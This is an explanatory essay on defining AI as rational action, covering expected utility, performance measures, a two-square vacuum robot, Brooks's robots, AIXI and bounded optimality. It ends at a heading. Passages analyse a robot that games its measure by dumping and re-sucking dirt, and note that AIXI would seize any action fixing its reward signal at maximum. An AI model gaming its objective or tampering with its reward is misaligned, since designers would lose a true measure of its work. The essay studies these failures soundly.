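# Artificial intelligence as rational action, and the need to put its objective into numbers

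## What it means to define artificial intelligence as doing the right thing

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that studies intelligence and tries to build machines that have it. Researchers have defined intelligence in several ways, but most of the field settled on judging a machine by how well it acts, regardless of how it thinks. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls a machine intelligent to the extent that "its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives".

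Someone has to supply those objectives. When outcomes are uncertain, they must be in a form that a machine can compare and average, which in practice nearly always means numbers. Much of the argument over the definition is about whether these numbers capture what people meant, and whether an intelligent system needs them at all.

### Agents and policies

An agent is anything that receives observations from an environment and acts on it. A person has eyes and hands, a robot has cameras and motors, and a program may only receive keystrokes and output text. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in the first edition of their widely used AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) treat the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They count even a clock as an agent, though a degenerate one because it acts without observing anything.

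A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every history of observations. In principle, one could write a policy as a table with a row for each history, but the table would be far too large in practice. The third edition's version of the chapter, also called *Intelligent Agents*, puts the table for chess at 10^150 entries or more, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. Real agents therefore run compact programs that produce the actions the table would list. Two programs that work quite differently can follow the same policy, and they are equally intelligent under a definition based only on action.

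### Four definitions, and the case for one of them

Definitions of AI differ in whether they concern thought or behaviour, and in whether the standard is human performance or an ideal called rationality. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook's third edition, Russell and Norvig sort eight definitions into the four categories these two distinctions produce.

Alan Turing's 1950 test concerns acting like a human. A machine passes if an interrogator who asks written questions cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote the replies. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon aimed at human thinking. They compared the order and timing of the steps in their General Problem Solver with those of people working on the same problems. Logicians, in a tradition that goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms, aimed at rational thinking and looked for rules of inference that never lead from true premises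 to a false conclusion. Russell and Norvig chose the remaining approach, acting rationally.

The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives two reasons for defining AI as rational action. First, rational action is more general than correct inference, because inference is only one way of arriving at a good action. Someone who touches a hot stove does better to recoil than to reason about it. Second, the standard of rationality is mathematically precise, so a researcher can work back from it to designs that provably meet it, which is hardly possible when the aim is to imitate people. The book makes a comparison with flight, which engineers achieved once they stopped copying birds and studied aerodynamics.

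The second reason is partly convenience, and a definition can be easy to do mathematics with and still miss something. The comparison with flight also depends on the assumption that intelligence, like lift, has principles that can be stated without mentioning the creatures that first displayed it. That may well be true, but the comparison does not establish it.

### The definition, and why a good decision can end badly

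According to the textbook, a rational agent responds to any sequence of observations with the action that has the highest expected score on its performance measure, judging by those observations and by what it knew beforehand. The performance measure is the outside criterion used to score how well the agent has done. What is rational at a given moment therefore depends on the performance measure, the agent's prior knowledge, the actions open to it and its observations so far, and the same behaviour may stop being rational if any of these changes.

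Because the definition refers to expected outcomes, a rational action can still turn out badly. Russell and Norvig give the example of a man who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées. There is no traffic, so he starts to cross, and a cargo door that fell off an airliner at 33,000 feet kills him. His decision to cross was still rational. Russell and Norvig remark that a pedestrian with radar for falling doors would have fared better without being any more rational. An irrational action can also turn out well, as when someone runs blindly across a busy road and survives by luck.

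Gathering information is part of acting rationally, so ignorance is not an excuse under this definition. An agent that steps into a busy road without looking acts irrationally, even though it has not observed the approaching truck. Crossing blind is a bad bet on the agent's own evidence, and it could have looked first, which had a better expected result.

To make "expected" exact, one assigns each outcome a number, its utility. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. *Making Simple Decisions* (2011), a set of university course slides, gives the formula in a form that comes to this:

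EU(a | e) = Σ P(s′ | a, e) × U(s′)

Here *a* is the action, *e* is the evidence, *s′* is a possible resulting state of the world, P is its probability and U is its utility. The sum is over all *s′*. The rule is to take the action with the highest EU.

Suppose an automated taxi has to get a passenger to a flight. The motorway gives it a 0.9 chance of arriving in good time, which its designer values at 100, and a 0.1 chance of a jam and a missed flight, valued at 0. The back roads are slow and uncomfortable but certain to get the passenger there in time, and the designer values that trip at 80. The motorway's expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, so the taxi takes the motorway. If the designer instead values a missed flight at −200, the motorway's expected utility falls to 90 − 20 = 70, and the taxi takes the back roads. With the same roads and traffic, the taxi's choice changes once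 the value of a missed flight falls below −100.

### Performance measure, goal, utility, reward and loss

People often use these five words interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about AI systems. The taxi example shows how their meanings differ.

An automated taxi's performance measure is the standard by which the company or the passengers judge it, some mixture of safety, speed, legality, comfort and profit. The standard has to come from outside the agent. *Intelligent Agents* points out that an agent that judged its own performance could achieve perfect rationality by deluding itself.

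A goal is a condition that either holds or does not, such as the passenger being at the airport.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred prospects have a higher probability-weighted average. When a designer builds one into the taxi, it serves as an internal copy of the performance measure. A taxi that maximises its utility also does well on the performance measure if the copy is accurate, but may do badly on it otherwise.

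Reward is a number that a learning agent receives at each step, along with its observations. Training increases the agent's total reward over time. In the textbook's example, the taxi gets no tips from passengers it has shaken about, and it may learn from this to drive more gently. The tip is evidence of the passenger's comfort but is distinct from it.

Training loss is a number that a learning procedure reduces by adjusting a model's internal parameters. It often measures the gap between the model's outputs and the desired ones. Training a language model to predict the next word involves a training loss, but that does not show that the finished model has predicting words as its goal, or that it has a utility function of any kind. Those claims need separate evidence about the trained model.

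An agent can also be rational without containing any of these numbers. In their Berkeley lecture slides, *Rational Decisions*, Russell and Song give the example of a lookup table for perfect noughts and crosses. The table holds only moves. The number is part of the standard by which people judge the agent, and it need not appear inside the machine.

### From Aristotle to the textbook

Russell traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as settled, as when a doctor asks how to heal, not whether to. In 1662 the theologian Antoine Arnauld brought in uncertainty by proposing to maximise the average monetary value of the outcome. Daniel Bernoulli saw in 1738 that this works badly for large sums, such as stakes in trading voyages, because each extra coin matters less to someone who already has many. He replaced money with utility, the value of the outcome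 to the person. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions on an agent's preferences under which it can be described as maximising expected utility.

This line of descent is perhaps neater than the actual history. The AI of the 1950s and 1960s mostly worked with goals. The General Problem Solver worked back from a desired end to the available means, and Russell and Norvig describe it as an implementation of Aristotle's procedure, 2,300 years later. They also acknowledge that AI research and the economics of rational choice developed separately for many years, and that decision theory came back into favour in AI only in the 1990s.

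In his 1980 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Newell described rational action without using utilities. He wanted to predict what an agent will do from its knowledge and goals, with no information about its machinery. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1981) proposes a "principle of rationality" for this purpose: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. The principle has no notion of a best action, so if two actions both reach the goal, both are acceptable. If there are two goals, the agent prefers actions that serve both.

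Newell acknowledged that an agent's knowledge and goals do not always determine its action. Sometimes no action serves both goals, and sometimes nobody can tell whether an action will reach its goal. He knew that game theory and decision theory had extensions for such cases, but he did not believe that any of them led to a principle that always determines the action. His example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady or the Tiger?*, in which a princess must signal her lover towards one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a rival he will marry. We cannot work out which door she chose, even from a full description of her knowledge and goals.

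In a footnote he rejects utility functions as a solution. He argues that they assume the agent has a complete set of preferences that already determines every choice, which leaves out the link from knowledge through goals to action that needed explaining. This is a serious objection to explaining the princess's nod afterwards by saying that her utility function favoured that door, but it has much less force against using a utility function to design a taxi. The taxi will turn one way or the other at the junction, so its designer cannot leave the conflict between speed and safety unresolved.

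### Why a goal is not enough

By 1995 Russell and Norvig had sided with the designer. They wrote that goals give only a crude distinction between "happy" and "unhappy" states, and they defined utility as a function from states to real numbers.

A numerical objective can fix several shortcomings of a goal. A goal doesn't rank partial successes, so a taxi that arrives five minutes after check-in closes counts the same as one that never arrives, because both fail to catch the flight. A goal also doesn't specify how to weigh speed against safety, and it gives no guidance when nothing is certain. Suppose the taxi can wait where it has a nine-in-ten chance of a £10 fare, or where it has a one-in-twenty chance of a £300 fare. The first place is better for the goal "find a passenger". But if pounds are the right unit of value, which Bernoulli would have questioned, the second is better, because its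 average return is £15 rather than £9.

A ranking of outcomes from best to worst is often all an agent needs. If each action has one certain outcome, the agent picks the action whose outcome ranks highest. A ranking is also enough if the agent cares only about the worst case. It isn't enough when the agent has to average over possible outcomes, as an example from Russell and Song shows. One option leads to outcomes worth 0 or 40, another to outcomes worth 20 or 30. With even odds, the averages are 20 and 25, so the second option is better. Squaring every value gives 0 or 1,600 for the first option and 400 or 900 for the second. The outcomes are still in the same order, but the averages are now 800 and 650, so the first option is better. Anyone who wants a machine to weigh risks therefore has to specify how much better one outcome is than another.

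### The standard model

In the 2021 edition, Russell and Norvig call this approach the "standard model", in which people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. A route-finder receives a cost for each step and a test for having arrived, and returns the path with the lowest total cost. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, receives a reward function and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and learns a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum. Likewise, control theorists minimise costs, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise utility or welfare. Russell writes that AI has worked within this model since its inception. That is fair if a goal like the General Problem Solver's counts as an objective, but much less so if the objective has to be a utility function.

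The edition that introduced the name also criticized the approach. According to its preface, the authors had previously assumed that designers give the machine its objective, but they no longer assume that the objective is fixed and known to the machine. Chess has a built-in objective, but driving does not, and a car whose only objective was safety would stay in the garage. When AI systems were confined to laboratories, a researcher who had written down a bad objective could reset the system and try again. Outside the laboratory, a bad objective has consequences, which get worse as the machine gets better at pursuing it. Russell proposes building machines that pursue human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are.

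He keeps the idea of maximising, however. He argues that people cannot write the objective down completely and correctly, and one could accept all of this and still think that an intelligent agent is one that maximises expected utility. Newell's doubt was different, because he thought that an agent's knowledge and goals may not determine what it does. Whether anyone can write down the right number is therefore a separate question from whether intelligence consists in maximising it.

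## A cleaning robot in two rooms, and how the performance measure decides what is rational

Both questions come up in the smallest example in Russell and Norvig's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The robot senses which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, but it cannot see the other square. At each step it moves left, moves right, sucks up dirt or does nothing.

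Suppose each square starts with one unit of dirt. The robot starts in A, knows that B is dirty too, and has ten steps. Dirt does not return by itself, but in this version the robot can also dump a unit of collected dirt back onto the floor.

### Ten steps, scored three ways

An obvious performance measure gives the robot one point for each unit of dirt it sucks up. *Intelligent Agents* points out that, under such a measure for an eight-hour shift, a rational agent can maximise its score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. In the ten-step world, the robot sucks at steps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, dumps at the steps in between, and earns 5 points without leaving A. A robot that cleans A, crosses to B and cleans B earns only 2 points, because no dirt is then left to collect. No policy earns more than 5, because the world starts with two units of dirt and each further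 point takes two steps, one to dump and one to suck.

Suppose instead that the robot gets one point for each square that is clean after each step. The robot that cleans both squares earns 1 point at step 1, when A becomes clean, and 1 more at step 2, while it moves to B. Both squares are clean from step 3 to step 10, which adds 8 × 2 = 16 points, for a total of 18. The dumping robot has a clean square only after steps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so it earns 5.

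Once both squares are clean, a robot can stop or shuttle between them for the remaining seven steps, and it scores 18 either way. With a penalty of one point per move, stopping scores higher. The robot that stops has moved once, so it gets 18 − 1 = 17. The robot that shuttles has moved at step 2 and at every step from 4 to 10, which is eight moves, so it gets 18 − 8 = 10.

| Policy | Dirt sucked up | Clean squares | Clean squares minus moves |
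|---|---|---|---|
| Suck and dump in A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Clean both, then stop | 2 | 18 | 17 |
| Clean both, then shuttle | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| Clean A and stay there | 1 | 10 | 10 |

If the performance measure deducts a point for each move, a robot that never visits room B scores the same as one that cleans both rooms and then keeps moving between them.

### What makes a policy rational

Whether any of these policies is rational depends on the performance measure. Shuttling is as good as anything else if only clean squares count, and it would be the best policy if the designer awarded points for moving. One of the textbook's exercises is to decide whether there is a task environment in which every agent is rational. There is, since a designer can choose a measure that gives every possible history the same score. Because the same behavior can be rational under different measures, watching the robot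 is not enough to work out which one its designer had in mind.

The available actions matter as much. If the robot cannot dump dirt, it can earn at most 2 points for sucking up dirt, and only by cleaning both squares. A designer who tested the measure on such a robot would discover the measure's flaw only after someone fitted a dumping mechanism.

The environment matters because stopping is best only if clean squares stay clean. In another exercise, titled "Small children", each clean square has a 10% chance of becoming dirty at each step. A square left alone for seven steps is then more likely to be dirty than clean, so a good robot has to go back and check.

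The best action also depends on what the robot knows. Suppose it has just cleaned A, loses a point for each move, and does not know whether B is dirty. If it crosses and finds B dirty, it can clean it at step 3 and gain a point at each of the eight steps from then on. If the probability that B is dirty is *p*, the expected gain from crossing is 8*p* − 1, so the robot should cross if *p* is more than one in eight. The gain shrinks as time runs out. At step 10 the robot should stay where it is even if B is certainly dirty, because it would have no step left in which to clean it.

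### Measuring the floor instead of the cleaning

Russell and Norvig conclude from the dumping robot that, as a general rule, a designer should base the performance measure on what people want in the environment rather than on how the designer thinks the agent should behave. The designer expects the robot to clean the floor by sucking up dirt, but rewarding it for sucking up dirt works only as long as this makes the floor cleaner.

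People measure the activity anyway because weighing the dirt is easier than measuring how clean the floor is, which is what one really wants to know. A footnote in the first edition's *Intelligent Agents* makes this point after describing a version of the loophole that needs no dumping mechanism, in which a clever agent brings in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleans it up. The difficulty disappears in a world of two imaginary squares, because we can stipulate which squares are clean. In a real house, someone has to inspect the floor or rely on the robot's dirt sensor, and a score based on the sensor again measures something other than the floor.

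A designer who scores the state of the world can still leave out something important. If the score covers only A and B, a robot that empties its dirt into the hallway can still get full marks. The penalty for moving also arguably breaks the rule, because it penalises an action. The textbook suggests penalising electricity use and noise, which are what people mind about a robot driving around. Moves are easier to count, but a penalty per move misses a robot that stands still with its motor running. The rule helps designers avoid one common mistake, of a kind that trained systems exploit, but it does not tell them what to include in the score.

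### Who chooses the weights

Nothing so far explains why the penalty for a move should be one point. If the penalty is *c* points, cleaning both squares and stopping earns 18 − *c*, while cleaning A and staying there earns 10. The rational robot cleans B if *c* is less than 8 and leaves it dirty if *c* is more than 8. The threshold rises if the robot has more time. In the textbook it has 1,000 steps, so cleaning B at step 3 gains 998 points, and the move is worth making even if the penalty is very large.

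Someone with a sleeping baby might reasonably set a high penalty for moves, and someone with a dust allergy a low one. Once the penalty is set, the definition of rationality determines what the robot should do about B, but it does not determine which penalty to choose.

Adding up points over time involves a similar choice. Suppose dirt keeps returning in a busier house. One robot always keeps exactly one square clean, so it earns 10 points in ten steps. Another keeps both squares clean for five steps and lets both get dirty for the other five, so it also earns 10. They are equally good by average cleanliness. The textbook's lecture slides, also called *Intelligent Agents*, list another option, a penalty for having more than some number of dirty squares. If a robot loses a point whenever more than one square is dirty, the steady robot still has 10 points, but the uneven one drops to 5. This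 penalty is probably right for a hospital ward, but not for a host who only needs the place clean when the guests arrive.

Russell and Norvig compare the case to choosing between a reckless life of highs and lows and a safe, humdrum one, or between an economy where everyone is moderately poor and one where some are rich and others very poor. They call this a deep philosophical question and leave it to the reader as an exercise. The 2021 edition of *Artificial Intelligence* adds that moral philosophy has several notions of the right thing, and that AI has generally kept to consequentialism, the view that behaviour should be judged by its consequences. That view leaves open which consequences count and how much. The first edition jokingly mentions a measure that gives the highest marks to a cleaning agent that also finds time to go windsurfing at the weekend. The definition of rationality would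 work just as well with that measure as with any other.

### What the robot contains

Like the lookup table for noughts and crosses, a cleaning robot can be rational without containing the score people use to judge it. The textbook's program for the vacuum robot has three rules: suck if the square is dirty; otherwise, move right if in A; and move left if in B. The program contains no score and no description of a clean floor. Russell and Norvig call this a simple reflex agent, one that responds only to what it senses now. When only clean squares count, it earns the maximum score of 18. They also claim that no agent has a higher expected score in their 1,000-step version, in which the robot does not know beforehand where the dirt is or where it will start.

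With a one-point penalty for each move, the same three rules score only 10, because the robot keeps moving back and forth. It has no memory. When it is in A and A is clean, its sensors give the same reading whether or not it has already cleaned B, so a simple reflex agent has to do the same thing in both cases. A designer who is sure that the robot will always start in A can change one rule so that it stays put when it is in B and B is clean. That robot scores 17, the maximum. But if it starts in B, it cleans B, never goes to A, and scores 10. One bit of memory, recording whether it has already visited the other square, raises the score to 17 from either start. A sensor that covers both squares would do the same without memory, though neither change gives the robot an objective.

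A goal-based agent has a description of the state it is trying to reach, here that A and B are both clean, and a model of what its actions do. It searches for a sequence of actions that leads to that state and finds suck, right, suck. If the owner later decides that the robot should finish in A, she adds this to the goal, and the robot works out that it must move left at the end. With a reflex robot, someone would have to rewrite the rules. However, the goal does not specify when B is not worth the trip.

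A utility-based agent also has a model, but it assigns a number to each outcome, so it can make that comparison. If the penalty for a move rises from 1 to 9, it calculates that cleaning both squares would now score 18 − 9 = 9, which is less than the 10 it gets for staying in A, so it stays without having to be told what the new penalty implies. The scores here leave out the time and computing power it needs to work through the possibilities.

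This flexibility helps only if the number the robot tries to raise matches the one people care about. If the designer wants clean squares but tells a robot that can dump dirt to maximize the amount it sucks up, the utility-based robot finds the dumping policy and scores 5 out of 18 on the designer's real measure. The reflex robot, with its three rules and no objective, scores 18. A reflex robot with bad rules would also behave badly, but in the same way each time, whereas a robot that plans will look for new ways to raise the wrong number whenever its abilities or surroundings change.

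### Brooks and robots without goals

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought AI researchers had put far too much inside the machine. In the 1980s he began building mobile robots from layers of simple controllers that ran at the same time, each connecting sensors to motors. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, and another made it wander. Higher layers could override lower ones, but no central part held a plan or a statement of the robot's purpose.

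He argued that a robot which keeps sensing its surroundings has little need for a detailed internal description of them, because the surroundings themselves are always up to date. He also pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce creatures that could move and perceive well than to get from those creatures to human reasoning. On this view, most of what makes behaviour competent is in place before anything like an explicit goal appears. The robot's exploring results from the interaction between the layers and the room, though an observer may say that the robot is trying to explore.

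Critics often took Brooks to oppose all internal representation, and he objected to this. *Intelligence without Representation* (Jordanous, 2020), a historical study that shares its title with his best-known paper, quotes a later clarification in which he allows partial models of the world but adds, "I reject explicit representations of goals within the machine."

This is a strong objection to trying to make a machine intelligent by installing goals in it, which is roughly how the General Problem Solver worked. It is a much weaker objection to defining intelligence as rational action. The 1995 *Intelligent Agents* states that an agent need not represent goals internally, since they only describe the measure by which people will judge its design. One of Brooks's robots, like the three-rule vacuum robot, could be perfectly rational by a measure that someone applied from outside.

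Brooks and the textbook can therefore agree on the definition and still disagree about how far machines can get without represented goals. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, concedes to Brooks that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, provided the creature's perception is tuned to the properties that matter for its task. But he holds that a creature can get only so far without concepts.

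The textbook describes a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Brooks can easily answer this example, because the beetle's mistake is that it stops sensing, and his robots sense all the time.

The sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and comes out to drag it inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and in the textbook's account she will repeat this dozens of times. She senses the caterpillar's position correctly each time and responds to it sensibly, but she doesn't notice that the routine is failing. A designer could fix a robot wasp without giving it a goal, by adding a rule to skip the check after the third attempt. But the designer would have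 to foresee each kind of interference. A robot that represented a stocked burrow as its goal could register that it was no closer after each attempt and try something else.

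## AIXI and a mail-sorting machine, or rational action with unlimited and limited computation

The scores for the cleaning robots did not count the time a robot spends working out its next move. That time hardly matters in a world of two squares, but in a larger one it can determine whether a machine acts well at all. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, asked what the best possible agent would do with unlimited computation. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian instead made the machine's speed and memory part of the problem.

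### An agent that considers every computable world

Hutter introduced his agent, AIXI, in 2000 as a mathematical definition that nobody can run. The textbook's rational agent may have built-in knowledge of its surroundings, while AIXI starts by assuming that some computer program could generate its surroundings and that short programs are more likely than long ones.

AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. To choose an action, AIXI does the following:

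1. It considers every computable environment, meaning every rule by which a program could turn the history so far into probabilities for the next observation and reward.
2. It gives each environment a starting weight of 2^−K. Here K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the weight.
3. It updates the weights by Bayes's rule. Environments that made an observation likely gain weight, and environments that ruled it out drop to zero.
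4. It works out the total reward that each possible policy would earn in each environment, averages these totals by weight, and takes the first action of the policy with the highest average.

In symbols, AIXI follows the policy π that maximises

Σ w(ν | h) × V(π, ν, h)

where *h* is the history so far, *w* is the current weight of environment ν, and V is the total reward that π can expect in ν from that point on. AIXI has to score the same policy in every environment, because it does not know which one it is in. *A Model-Free Universal AI* defines AIXI in this way, as the *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) phrase has it, as the "Bayes-optimal agent" for its starting weights.

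Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made the fullest case for judging intelligence by this standard in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They use an example to show how the weights work. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player keeps the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no, but in the thirteenth round the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes.

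After twelve rounds of yes, the player's evidence fits both a rule under which yes always wins and a rule with the gun in it. If these are the only two candidates and the rule with the gun takes ten more bits to write, its weight is 1,024 times smaller, and nothing the player has seen changes that ratio. If reward counts only the money, another yes is worth $80 × 1,024/1,025, or about $79.92, and a single no followed by yeses is worth $70. AIXI therefore says yes and dies, but Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, much as Russell and Norvig count the man on the Champs-Élysées as rational.

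### Measuring intelligence across all environments

From ten psychologists' definitions, Legg and Hutter distil the idea that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

The sum is over all computable environments μ, and V is the expected total reward in μ for the agent with policy π. Legg and Hutter limit the total reward in each environment to at most 1, so they don't have to choose a discount factor.

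Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude learner scores higher because it gets some reward in almost every environment. It keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time, and acts at random otherwise. AIXI has the highest possible score, since it maximises this sum.

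The measure averages over goals as well as worlds, because each environment sets its own rewards. Some environments reward cleaning floors and others reward dumping dirt, and an agent gets credit for learning to do whatever is rewarded. Nobody has to write down the right objective to measure intelligence this way, although someone still has to do so before putting the agent to work. An agent that minimised reward as skilfully as AIXI maximises it would get the lowest score of all, even though it would need the same understanding of its environment.

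A program's length depends on the language, so K is defined only after someone chooses a reference machine to run the programs. Suppose there are only two environments, P and Q. On one machine, P has a complexity of 2 bits and Q has a complexity of 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. On another machine, the complexities are reversed.

| Agent | Reward in P | Reward in Q | Score if P has 2 bits, Q 5 | Score if P has 5 bits, Q 2 |
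|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| Y | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.266 |

X is the more intelligent agent on the first machine and Y on the second, though neither has changed its behaviour.

Legg and Hutter knew that K depends on the machine, but they expected the effect to be small. One universal machine can run a translator for another, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to any program. But the weights are powers of two, so a difference of three bits changes a weight by a factor of eight, which is enough to reverse the order of X and Y.

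### How a bad prior can ruin AIXI

The translator argument works better for prediction than for action. AIXI takes its weights from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, where changing the machine changes the limit on a predictor's errors only by a constant. A predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, but an agent sees only the results of the action it took, so it may never discover that its initial weights were wrong.

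Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this difference to show that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI behave absurdly. They take any computable policy, however silly, and construct an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the environment gives no reward from then on. They call this "going to hell", and they use the term "dogmatic prior" for a set of starting weights that makes such an environment very likely.

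Suppose the environment with hell in it has ten times the weight of the usual mixture, and the silly policy earns an average reward of 0.3. If AIXI departs from the policy, it expects no reward with probability 10/11 and a reward of at most 1 with probability 1/11. Departing is therefore worth at most about 0.09, so AIXI stays with the policy. Experience never corrects the mistake, because the two possibilities look identical until AIXI departs. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, such an agent gets a third of the bits right in a prediction task, which is worse than tossing a coin.

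In a result titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid", Leike and Hutter show that for any reference machine, there is a second machine whose version of AIXI scores as close as one likes to the minimum on the first machine's measure. There is also a machine on which doing nothing scores almost the maximum. Hutter had proved earlier that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. He and Leike show that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes other policies.

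Leike and Hutter agree that the reference machines behind these contrived priors are unnatural, but they know of no successful account of which machines are natural. Even if we required a short translator to and from some standard machine, we would still have to choose the standard, and the requirement might not exclude dogmatic priors. With the numbers above, the dogmatic machine needs at most four extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, and the translator in the other direction can be fairly short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

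Extra exploration would help more. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the best possible with any reference machine. But it has to try actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

The 2025 paper *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* objects to an earlier step, Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor (the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data) to motivate their definition. Two hypotheses that fit the data equally well can lead to opposite actions, as in the game with the gun, and the shorter one is safer to act on only if the world tends to be simple in the reference machine's language.

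### An agent outside its world, with its reward supplied

The possible worlds that AIXI considers do not include AIXI itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a "Cartesian dualist", an agent that assumes it acts on its environment from outside and that no event can overwrite its policy. A household robot built on this pattern could represent a fall downstairs that leads to low reward, but not one that damages its processor and changes how it makes decisions.

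AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so if two AIXIs played against each other, neither would have its opponent among the environments it considers. An obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*, researchers usually assume that this fails, but they had not proved it. The fix is hard to analyze because the process that produces the agent's actions is not among its hypotheses.

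AIXI also takes its reward as given. Legg and Hutter add a channel whose signal indicates how good the agent's situation is, and they define the agent's goal as getting as much of that signal as it can. This assumes the reward hypothesis, which holds that a sum of rewards can express whatever people want the agent to do. Because the signal itself is the goal, AIXI has every reason to take any available action that fixes the signal at its maximum, regardless of what happens to the thing the signal was supposed to measure.

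### What the ideal is good for

Legg and Hutter offered their measure as a definition rather than a practical test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is roughly one with no pattern that a program could exploit. No one can check a sequence for every such pattern, but if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. On this view, it is better to have a clean definition and imperfect tests for it.

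This is a good defence against the complaint that AIXI is incomputable, but a weaker one against Leike and Hutter's results on bad priors. In his original abstract, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) reprints, Hutter calls the model "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Those results make "unbiased" hard to defend. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a reference machine.

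Recent work mostly claims only that AIXI is optimal relative to its prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats AIXI as a standard for a single agent, but notes that a bad prior can stop it from ever learning to act well. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proposes an agent whose prior is over predictions of future reward instead of environments, so AIXI's design is not the only candidate for the ideal.

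AIXI clarifies what acting well would mean for an agent that knew almost nothing at the start. It is much less helpful for designing a program that must meet a deadline on a real computer, because the best program for a slow machine need not resemble a cut-down AIXI.

### Sorting letters before the next one arrives

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), start from a mail-sorting machine that photographs the address on a letter, reads the postcode and sends the letter to a bin. It has to finish before the next letter arrives, and it cannot predict when that will be. They distinguish four standards for calling such a machine rational.

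A perfectly rational agent meets the textbook's standard of maximising expected utility at every instant. A perfectly rational mail sorter picks the best bin as soon as it has the image, without spending any time computing. No real machine can do this outside trivial environments.

A system is calculatively rational if it eventually returns the action that would have been best when it began deliberating. A mail-sorting machine can meet this standard even if it chooses the right bin long after the next letter has jammed it. Russell and Subramanian remark that a calculatively rational chess program may take 10^50 times too long to find the right move.

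Metalevel rationality means choosing the best combination of computation and action for each decision. The sorter would first work out which reading method is worth running on each letter. But working that out also takes time, and it is often harder than reading the postcode.

Bounded optimality applies to the program instead of the individual action or calculation. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine can run does better on average in the environments it will face. The formula is

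l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs *l* in L_M

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each. V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs the program *l*, including the effects of every delay.

Suppose the sorter has three reading programs, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The sorter scores 1 if it sorts the current letter correctly, and 0 if it puts the letter in the wrong bin or has no answer before the next one arrives. A program that needs five seconds finishes in time with probability 0.5. If half of its answers are right, its expected score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

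| Program | Accuracy | Running time | Expected score | Score on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 s | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 s | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 s | 0.21 | 0.455 |

The medium program scores higher than the slow one, even though the slow one is more accurate when it finishes. The slow program does best on a machine twice as fast. If letters arrive within five seconds, as they might before Christmas, the original machine does best with the quick program, which scores 0.12 while the other two never finish.

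A sorter can also run several programs in turn and use the best answer it has when the next letter arrives. Russell and Subramanian simulated this with 40 neural networks of different speeds. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware, and its advantage grew as arrival times became less regular. They assumed a curve relating accuracy to running time, so a real sorting office might gain more or less.

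### Does the problem only move to the designer?

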